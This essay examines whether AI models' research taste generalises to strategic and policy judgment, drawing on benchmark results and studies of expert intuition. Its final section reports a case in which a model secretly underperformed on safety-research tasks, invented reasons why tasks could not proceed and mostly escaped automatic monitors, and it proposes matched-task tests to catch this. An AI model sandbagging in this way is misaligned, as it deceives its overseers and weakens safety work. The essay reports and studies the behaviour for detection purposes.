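The ratings came from eleven reviewers, who read 192 documents without knowing which came from AI. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| | 2026 papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
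| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 |

The review also tested whether the AI proposals without a human counterpart were good ideas that people had missed. Reviewers expected these to succeed least, rating them 26 points below comparable papers, compared with 15 points below for proposals that had a counterpart. So most were probably just weaker ideas. However, reviewers guessed that AI had written 86 percent of the proposals, which may have lowered their ratings. The papers also have an advantage on expected success because people tend to publish projects that worked.

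Other research suggests that AI research ideas are less varied than people's. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models from several families mostly proposed combining existing work, while people identified many more kinds of research opportunity.

### Next steps and new evaluations

Researchers also have to decide what to look into next within a project. This is a smaller decision than choosing a problem, but there is often no score for it either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test using 129 moments from early 2026 when one of the company's researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended question such as why a training run kept crashing, went off in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether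 the model or the researcher had the better idea. It favored Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

The test favored the models because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher went wrong. In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. A model that won 64 percent of the time in the first case and 20 percent in the second would beat the researchers overall only if they went wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. The improvement over five months is better evidence than the win rate itself. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose, but thinks taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, like explaining jokes.

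METR tested less structured work in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks. The models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but still have a long way to go on some of them. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

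Designing an evaluation is a good test of problem selection, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. Disagreement among the staff is unlikely to explain the result, since random disagreement would have let a few designs through.

### Weak judgment or a noisy measure

The low scores may mean that AI is bad at choosing problems, or they may be uninformative because the experts who set the standard disagree with each other.

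As a rough model of expert disagreement, suppose each pair of proposals has a right answer and each expert independently finds it with probability *q*. Two experts then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

| Comparisons | How often two experts agree | How often each is right |
|---|---|---|
| First impressions | 53% | 62% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| The final 92 pairs | 77% | 87% |

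A perfect judge would match first impressions only 62 percent of the time, so a benchmark built from them could hardly distinguish excellent taste from taste slightly better than chance. On the final pairs, a perfect judge would score about 87 percent. Fable 5's score of 60 percent would mean that it finds the right answer about 64 percent of the time, so noise in the judgments lowers its score by only a few points. The noise would not change the score of a model at 50 percent.

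The pairs on which other researchers rejected the label support the same conclusion. If the models had good taste and the labels were often wrong, the models should do well on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers backed the label and badly on the 16 where most didn't. Kimi K3 scored 57 percent on the first group and 56 percent on the second. Fable 5 scored 64 and 56 percent, a small difference.

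Noise makes it hard to say how far behind the best models are. Four proposals each appear in ten of the 92 pairs, and without them the researchers' agreement drops to 70 percent while Fable 5 scores 62 percent. The calculation also can't detect errors that experts share, so a model that avoided a common prejudice would lose points for it. Weak judgment seems the better explanation for most models, but the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers could be small, and *TASTE* has no results for models released after July 2026.

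If most models really are bad at choosing problems, that skill is developing separately from experimental taste. Opus 5 needed slightly less computing than the best human expert on four TasteVal tasks, yet it scored 51 percent on TASTE. This supports the premise that full automation has to wait for a kind of judgment that is hard to verify. But it also weakens the case for carry-over, because if skill at choosing experiments hasn't spread to choosing problems in the same field, there is less reason to expect it to spread to judgment about arms treaties.

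Someone who believes that research ability and broader judgment are linked could reply that tuning a recipe against a score isn't the relevant kind of judgment, and that whatever teaches AI to choose problems will also teach it strategy. That is a reasonable defense, but the argument then depends entirely on problem selection, which a company could leave to a few people while automating everything else.

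If measures of how well AI chooses problems are mostly noise, AI may already choose better than its scores suggest, and a company might not notice when it becomes good enough. The premise that research needs taste would also be weaker, because researchers whose first impressions barely agree may not lose much by letting an AI choose among plausible proposals, as long as it avoids the clearly bad ones. Noise would also make it harder to train AI specifically to choose problems, so the skill would have to come from general improvement, which is more likely to improve strategic judgment as well.

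Developers may eventually get better training data on problem selection from their own projects. At two projects per researcher per year, a company with a thousand researchers would have only about 2,000 outcomes a year to learn from. If AI agents cut a typical project from six months to a week, the same number of project teams would produce about 26 times as many. Companies could then more easily train problem selection the way they can already train experimental taste, and an AI could learn it from research alone.

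## Whether skill at choosing experiments carries over to decisions outside research

An AI that had learned from thousands of finished projects which research problems are worth the effort might still give poor advice on whether to sign an arms treaty. Anyone who expects research automation to bring wider judgment needs a reason to think that research skill produces strategic skill, or that the two share a cause. Psychologists have long studied a similar question about when experience gives human experts excellent instincts rather than just confidence.

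### When experience produces good judgment

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often expert intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition works well. They expected to disagree when they began a joint paper, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable clues about what will happen, and enough practice to learn those clues.

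Fire crew commanders meet both conditions. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander with ten years on the job has seen many fires. Klein's team found that commanders usually thought of one plausible plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. The team had expected them to compare two options.

Long-range political forecasting lacks the regularity that people need to develop skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years testing experts' long-term forecasts of political events, and the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible because large historical developments are too complex. They asked readers to imagine that the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, which would have made the twentieth century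 very different in ways nobody can specify.

Uncertainty alone doesn't rule out skill. Luck decides many hands of poker, but good players win over time. In a passage reproduced on the blog gaddeswarup (2011), the two psychologists group warfare with poker because the best moves reliably improve the chance of success. So people can learn some kinds of strategic judgment, and AI may also be unable to learn the kinds that people can't.

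Kahneman and Klein also thought that most professionals are expert at only part of their job, a pattern they called fractionated expertise. Auditors who are good at checking what customers owe a company may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. An AI has the same kind of uneven skill if it chooses experiments better than experts do but chooses among research proposals worse than they do on *TASTE*.

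### Experiments compared with treaties and regulations

Small machine learning experiments meet both conditions. If a researcher trains the same model twice, the results differ by a measurable amount, and a change that helped last week will usually help this week. Researchers get results within hours, and a company can collect thousands of them a year.

In diplomacy, governments respond to threats and rewards in somewhat regular ways, and a negotiator finds out within minutes that the other side dislikes an offer. An AI could probably learn a good deal about bargaining from this feedback. But it may take decades to learn whether a treaty was wise, and by then the countries have new leaders and new weapons. Regulation has the same problem, and companies also change their behavior to get around each rule, so a lesson from the last rule may not apply to the next.

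Suppose an adviser answers a series of yes-or-no questions whose outcomes eventually become clear. Let *d* be how far the adviser's accuracy exceeds one half, the accuracy expected from flipping a coin. An evaluator needs roughly 2/*d*² decisions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5 percent chance of mistaking luck for skill.

| How often the adviser is right | Decisions needed to show it |
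|---|---|
| 80% | about 20 |
| 60% | about 200 |
| 55% | about 800 |

An AI that learns from outcomes has much the same problem as an evaluator, since it can't tell a good habit from a lucky one any faster. A company with a thousand researchers who each run two experiments a week gets 200 results in half a working day. A government might not make 200 comparable decisions about powerful technologies in a century. Strategy is also less predictable than research, so even an excellent adviser would probably be right closer to 55 percent of the time than 80 on hard questions. It would therefore take more cases to distinguish the adviser's skill from luck, even though fewer are available.

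Business strategy offers slightly more opportunity to learn from experience. Collins, in *Expertise*, doubts that managers see enough mergers in a career to learn which ones to pursue, even if reliable clues exist. Recruiters make many more decisions but seldom learn how they turned out. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, distinguish expertise from intelligence, which they describe as pure reasoning ability. Expertise comes from experience with immediate, accurate feedback, so an AI could reason better than any minister and still lack expertise.

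However, an AI can also learn from other people's decisions. Lee (2024) argued in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* that the only way to test long-term wisdom is to let an agent decide, wait years, and see whether it got closer to its goals. Evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to do this with humans, but AI companies don't. Seth Herd replied that people learn wisdom mainly from stories about other people's successes and failures rather than from their own, and that an AI can read far more of those stories.

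Lee accepted the point but doubted that it would make an AI much wiser. People pass on stories that are surprising or that support what they already believe, and they leave out awkward details. Lee guessed that someone who wasn't very wise could study such stories for decades and become perhaps one standard deviation wiser. Plenty of people know a lot of history and still judge new situations badly.

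The records that helped Claude predict changes to training recipes were much better than stories because they listed failures along with successes, and within each setting, every change started from the same recipe and was scored the same way. A history of arms control has neither feature, since historians write little about treaties that nobody proposed, and no two treaties started from the same situation.

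### Why taste may stay where AI learned it

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the most detailed case that skill at research doesn't carry over to other decisions. Reed thinks AI gets good at whatever it can practice, and that AI companies lack the data to let it practice most things. An AI that automates its own research would get better at research and at benchmarks, while its skill at running a large company might hardly change. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

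Some of the evidence comes from how companies train models now. Mechanize, which sells practice environments to AI companies, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model. If practice on one task easily improved performance on others, companies wouldn't need to buy so many environments. This inference is reasonable, but a company in a hurry might pay for quick fixes even if slower, broader improvement were coming.

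Reed also distinguishes writing about a task from a record of someone doing it. Programmers leave behind code, so a model that predicts code well is already doing much of a programmer's job, whereas negotiators leave memoirs and commentary. Reed compares training on these to teaching a program chess from commentary instead of games, and offers the card game Dominion as a small test. Advice on how to win is plentiful online, and Claude can write convincingly about it, but it isn't a strong player.

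Reed thinks greater skill at learning from few examples would not help where there are no examples. Simulation would not help either, because a simulated election contains only what its designers already believe about voters. Real voters and customers reveal their preferences by acting, and the information doesn't exist until they do. Reed expects AI to acquire most skills only as people use it throughout the economy.

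AI companies do have some of this information, since people already ask their models for advice about work, money and politics. But the companies seldom learn what the person did or how it turned out. Reed's argument is weakest for tasks with some written record of moves and results, such as lawsuits, takeover bids and published negotiations, and strongest for rare decisions made in private, including many that a government would face during an AI emergency.

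In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives further reasons why AI may stay good at some tasks and bad at others that seem equally hard. One is that some work depends on information that is hard to paste into a model. For example, a colleague of Toner's manages research grants at a university, where some of the written guidance is out of date and the job depends on knowing whom to ask for an exception.

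Another of Toner's reasons is that scientists use AI in a cooperative setting, while military users face opponents who are trying hard to make it fail. Experiments and diplomacy differ in the same way, even when both have plenty of data. A language model in training doesn't alter its results to mislead the researcher, but a rival government may stage a troop movement or leak a false document because it expects analysts to notice. Taste learned only from experiments includes no practice at considering who might have arranged the evidence and why.

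Toner's argument is about when AI will gain different abilities and in what order. Toner does not claim that AI will never master these tasks, and accepts that people who expect automated research to even out those abilities may be right.

Research taste also goes out of date, and the essay *You can't skip exploration* compares it to capital that loses value. General habits such as open-mindedness and planning for informative surprises transfer between subjects, but the feel for which experiment will be informative comes from working in one subject. Experts do contribute to other fields, almost always after spending time learning them. If an instinct about last year's models misleads researchers about this year's, it seems unlikely to help with decisions about export controls.

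But an AI that keeps its taste current must be able to form new instincts quickly, and that ability could be useful anywhere. It might be the most valuable thing an automated researcher could bring to a new subject, though it would help much more in a field with many clear outcomes to learn from than in one with few.

The best direct measurements suggest that judgment about research carries over less to fields further from the one where it was learned. When Tong and colleagues trained a model to spot highly cited papers using only computer science, its accuracy improved about 70 percent as much in physics as in computer science, and 37 percent as much in mathematics. All three are academic fields in which the same kind of reader gives the same kind of credit, and policy advice is much further from computer science than physics or mathematics is.

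### Why judgment may improve everywhere at once

Taste and strategy could still improve together without gains in one causing gains in the other, if general improvements in AI raise both. Jaffe and Sherburn found a link between TasteVal scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which such a common cause would produce.

Most of the benchmarks in the index have checkable answers, though, so the match shows that one checkable skill improves along with others. Almost anything that AI does better each year would also correlate with the index, even if the two had separate causes. A better test would compare models of the same age, some trained broadly and others mainly on research.

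A high score on the index may not mean that a model does ordinary work well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The evidence from peer review is more favorable. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews of scholarly articles with well-paid expert reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the two researchers could construct. Earlier comparisons were mixed. Human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than AI about 119 articles at one medical journal, while editors at a cardiology journal preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven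 criteria.

This is evidence that AI judgment has improved outside machine learning, on work where experts often disagree. But reviewing a finished article mostly means checking whether the evidence supports the claims, which is more like interpreting an experiment than deciding what a government should do next.

Models had more trouble with ideas in a much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026). In it, 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The models did worst in fields where several schools of thought compete and the meaning of a finding depends on its context. No model proposed on its own that an effect might not exist, which people do more readily. Both weaknesses may matter outside research, because strategy has even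 more competing schools of thought and government advisers often have to say that a favored policy won't have any effect.

In the same study, leading models also rated the ideas, and their ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists'. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings beat the leading models by up to 27 percent. This is evidence against the view that general ability brings good judgment in every field, since a much weaker model did better after learning what people in these fields value. But it also suggests that a company with enough ratings could teach such judgment fairly cheaply.

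In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein discuss, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose 861 patients from personality tests, then built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments. The models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians, because a formula, unlike a person, always judges the same case the same way. An AI trained to imitate experienced diplomats might likewise give more consistent advice than any of them without learning how a treaty turned out. But it would also copy any mistake that all the diplomats make.

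### A test in political science

Andy Hall and Andy Myers tested AI judgment in a field much closer to policy. They named their test SnyderBench after James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who advised Hall's doctorate, and published the results on November 23, 2026.

Hall and Myers gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. They then asked each model 15 times to propose a study of American politics with an important causal question and a convincing way to answer it, which produced more than 260 usable proposals. Doctoral students in American politics and AI graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Hall and Myers chose students who didn't know Snyder's work well.

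For each pair of studies, the graders judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about something important in American politics, assuming nobody knew the answer yet. The first judgment is close to experimental taste, and the second is close to problem selection.

Older models' study designs usually lost to Snyder's, and GPT-4's won only 9 percent of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the effect of the policy from whatever led those states to adopt it. From January 2026, nearly all the leading models produced better designs than those in Snyder's papers. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which some accident makes otherwise similar places differ. For example, two towns on either side of a state border may be alike in almost everything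 except a law.

*测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the scores. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93 percent of the design comparisons. GPT-6.1 Sol and the small GPT-6 Luna were close behind, and the newest Anthropic models were somewhat lower. No model released before 2026 won more than half of the comparisons on the importance of the question. Claude Fable 5.1 was the only one of the 19 models that clearly beat Snyder. No OpenAI model reached 50 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some cheaper models.

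The design results slightly overstate the models' skill. Snyder wrote many of the papers decades ago, and standards for causal evidence in political science have risen since. The graders also judged the plans without seeing them carried out. Luna scored well, but its plans may share the weakness Kanke found in its machine learning experiments, which looked sound but often gave no clear answer. A plan can also fail for lack of data. For example, a natural experiment can't be done if the records from those two towns are missing.

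The comparison of questions, however, put the models at a disadvantage. Hall and Myers took Snyder's questions from highly cited papers, so these were the ones that turned out well over a long career, while the models' proposals had not been selected. A fairer comparison would include questions that Snyder considered and dropped.

The students also showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political science question means anything definite, or whether people value a question partly because a person thought of it. Random grading can't fully explain the results, because every model would then win about half the time. Students can lean the same way and still agree little more often than chance. If two students each independently preferred Snyder's question 60 percent of the time, they would agree on only 52 percent of pairs.

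The jump in design skill came within weeks of the speedup in progress on TasteVal, although political science and language model training have little in common. Either the models' skill at designing studies spread between the two fields or the same general improvement raised both. Skill at choosing questions lagged in both fields, so the gap seems to be between designing a good test and deciding what is worth testing, whatever the subject.

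An AI with these abilities could probably help a government learn whether past licensing rules made industries safer, by finding places where similar companies faced different rules. It would be less reliable at telling ministers when licensing is a distraction and they should worry about stolen models instead.

### Using automated researchers to build a better adviser

Even if research taste teaches an AI nothing about strategy, automated researchers could set out to build an AI that is good at strategy, as Lee mentions. A company would have to assign them to the problem, and they would need a way to tell whether they are succeeding.

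Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers this question for tools that help people work out what is true. Forethought thinks the main obstacle two years ago was weak AI models and is now a lack of effort in building the tools. Once AI does most of the development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing could build strong versions quickly. The hard parts would then be getting people to trust the right tools and obtaining ground truth, an independent way to know that an answer is correct.

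Forecasts can be checked against what happened, and developers don't always have to wait for the outcome. Forethought suggests training models only on text from before a certain date, then testing them on later events. For example, a model trained on text up to the end of 1984 could estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would agree within three years to scrap a whole class of missiles. The developer could score the forecast at once, because the two countries made such an agreement in December 1987. Thousands of such questions would give an AI something like the rapid feedback that firefighters get.

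This looks like the most promising way to teach an AI part of strategic judgment, but it teaches forecasting more than choosing. We know from history that the two countries signed, but not what would have happened if they hadn't, which an adviser needs to know to say whether signing was wise. Where events are too irregular for anyone to predict, the best the AI can learn is to admit that it doesn't know, though that would still be an improvement on many human experts.

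Conceptual research is harder to train for. Training can reward explanations that people find helpful, but people are bad at telling whether an explanation has made something clearer or only satisfied them. Forethought worries that tools trained this way would become persuasive without becoming accurate, and that nobody would notice. It also worries that people could come to trust a mediocre tool early, making it hard to replace. People might trust an AI with an excellent forecasting record on questions of value, even though its record is no evidence of good judgment on them.

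More human judges would help, but automated research makes them scarcer relative to the work they would have to judge. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would write about a trillion tokens a day, while a thousand people reading full time could read about a hundred million words, or one part in ten thousand. Research that a computer can score would also crowd out work on strategic judgment, as it would alignment research.

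Delay in the outside world may matter even more. The AI 2027 forecasters' guesses imply that the step from AI research to every other cognitive task would take about 32 years of unaided human work, or about six days at the fastest speedup they assumed. But if 1 percent of that work is waiting for events that AI can't hurry, such as a customer's decision or the effect of a new rule, the waiting alone would take almost four months. At 10 percent, it would take more than three years. The forecast and Reed's essay differ mostly over the size of this fraction, which nobody has measured.

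Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on how to make very capable AI safe, is more hopeful about a similar problem. He wants AI to automate alignment research, which he divides into work that improves a metric, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. Humans have a good record of evaluating ordinary science, so he would automate the empirical work first and use it to study how to evaluate the rest, for example by testing how well people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

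The same plan might work for strategic advice. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments in which people receive AI advice on questions whose answers the experimenters know. The results could show which ways of presenting arguments help people reach the truth. Carlsmith adds that AI companies have commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems, since the same problems hold up automation in other fields. But the solutions could come too late, after AI has advanced far beyond the people who must check it.

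### An adviser that holds back

An AI may have good judgment and still not use it for the person asking. Carlsmith distinguishes AI that isn't capable of excellent research from AI that is capable but doesn't deliver it. Sometimes the cause is harmless, for instance when developers haven't done the work needed to get good results on a particular task. In the worst case, the AI deliberately does poor work to pursue its own aims.

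OpenAI described a case between these in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Its staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra dropping approaches that worked and making up reasons why a task couldn't continue. The company then compared matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the purpose was safety research and about 16 percent when it was research on making AI more capable. The safety framing therefore reduced the model's output by more than a third, on work it was evidently able to do.

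The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. In Astra, the gap widened during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The poor work tended to accompany ethical doubts about the task. Some tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring, were unpleasant if taken at face value, and OpenAI thought it might have been right to openly refuse many of them. But Astra did the work badly without saying so, and OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed it.

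This finding shows that a model's ability can improve while its willingness to use that ability becomes less dependable. It doesn't show that Astra would give dishonest advice to a government, since the tasks were coding and the doubts concerned particular kinds of work. But deciding whether to pause AI development, or whether to let one company control a powerful model, could raise ethical doubts at least as strong.

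The gap was easy to measure in coding because OpenAI could count finished items. With strategic advice, a mediocre answer might reflect a hard question, a weak model or a model that was holding back, and the person asking couldn't tell which. The adviser's confidence wouldn't help them. Kahneman and Klein describe how Kahneman, as a young army psychologist, felt sure which officer candidates would do well, and still felt sure after statistics showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. They recommend judging advice by how predictable the subject is and how much chance the adviser has had to learn about it. That can show a minister whether the adviser could know the answer, but not whether it is holding back.

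A government could borrow OpenAI's method of matched tasks by describing a dispute between two AI companies, asking a model who should give way, then swapping the companies' names and asking again. If the advice changes with the names, the model favors one of the companies. The method works less well when the model's doubts are about the decision itself, because any version of the question that removes the doubts also changes the decision. The test would also miss a model that held back its best arguments in both versions.
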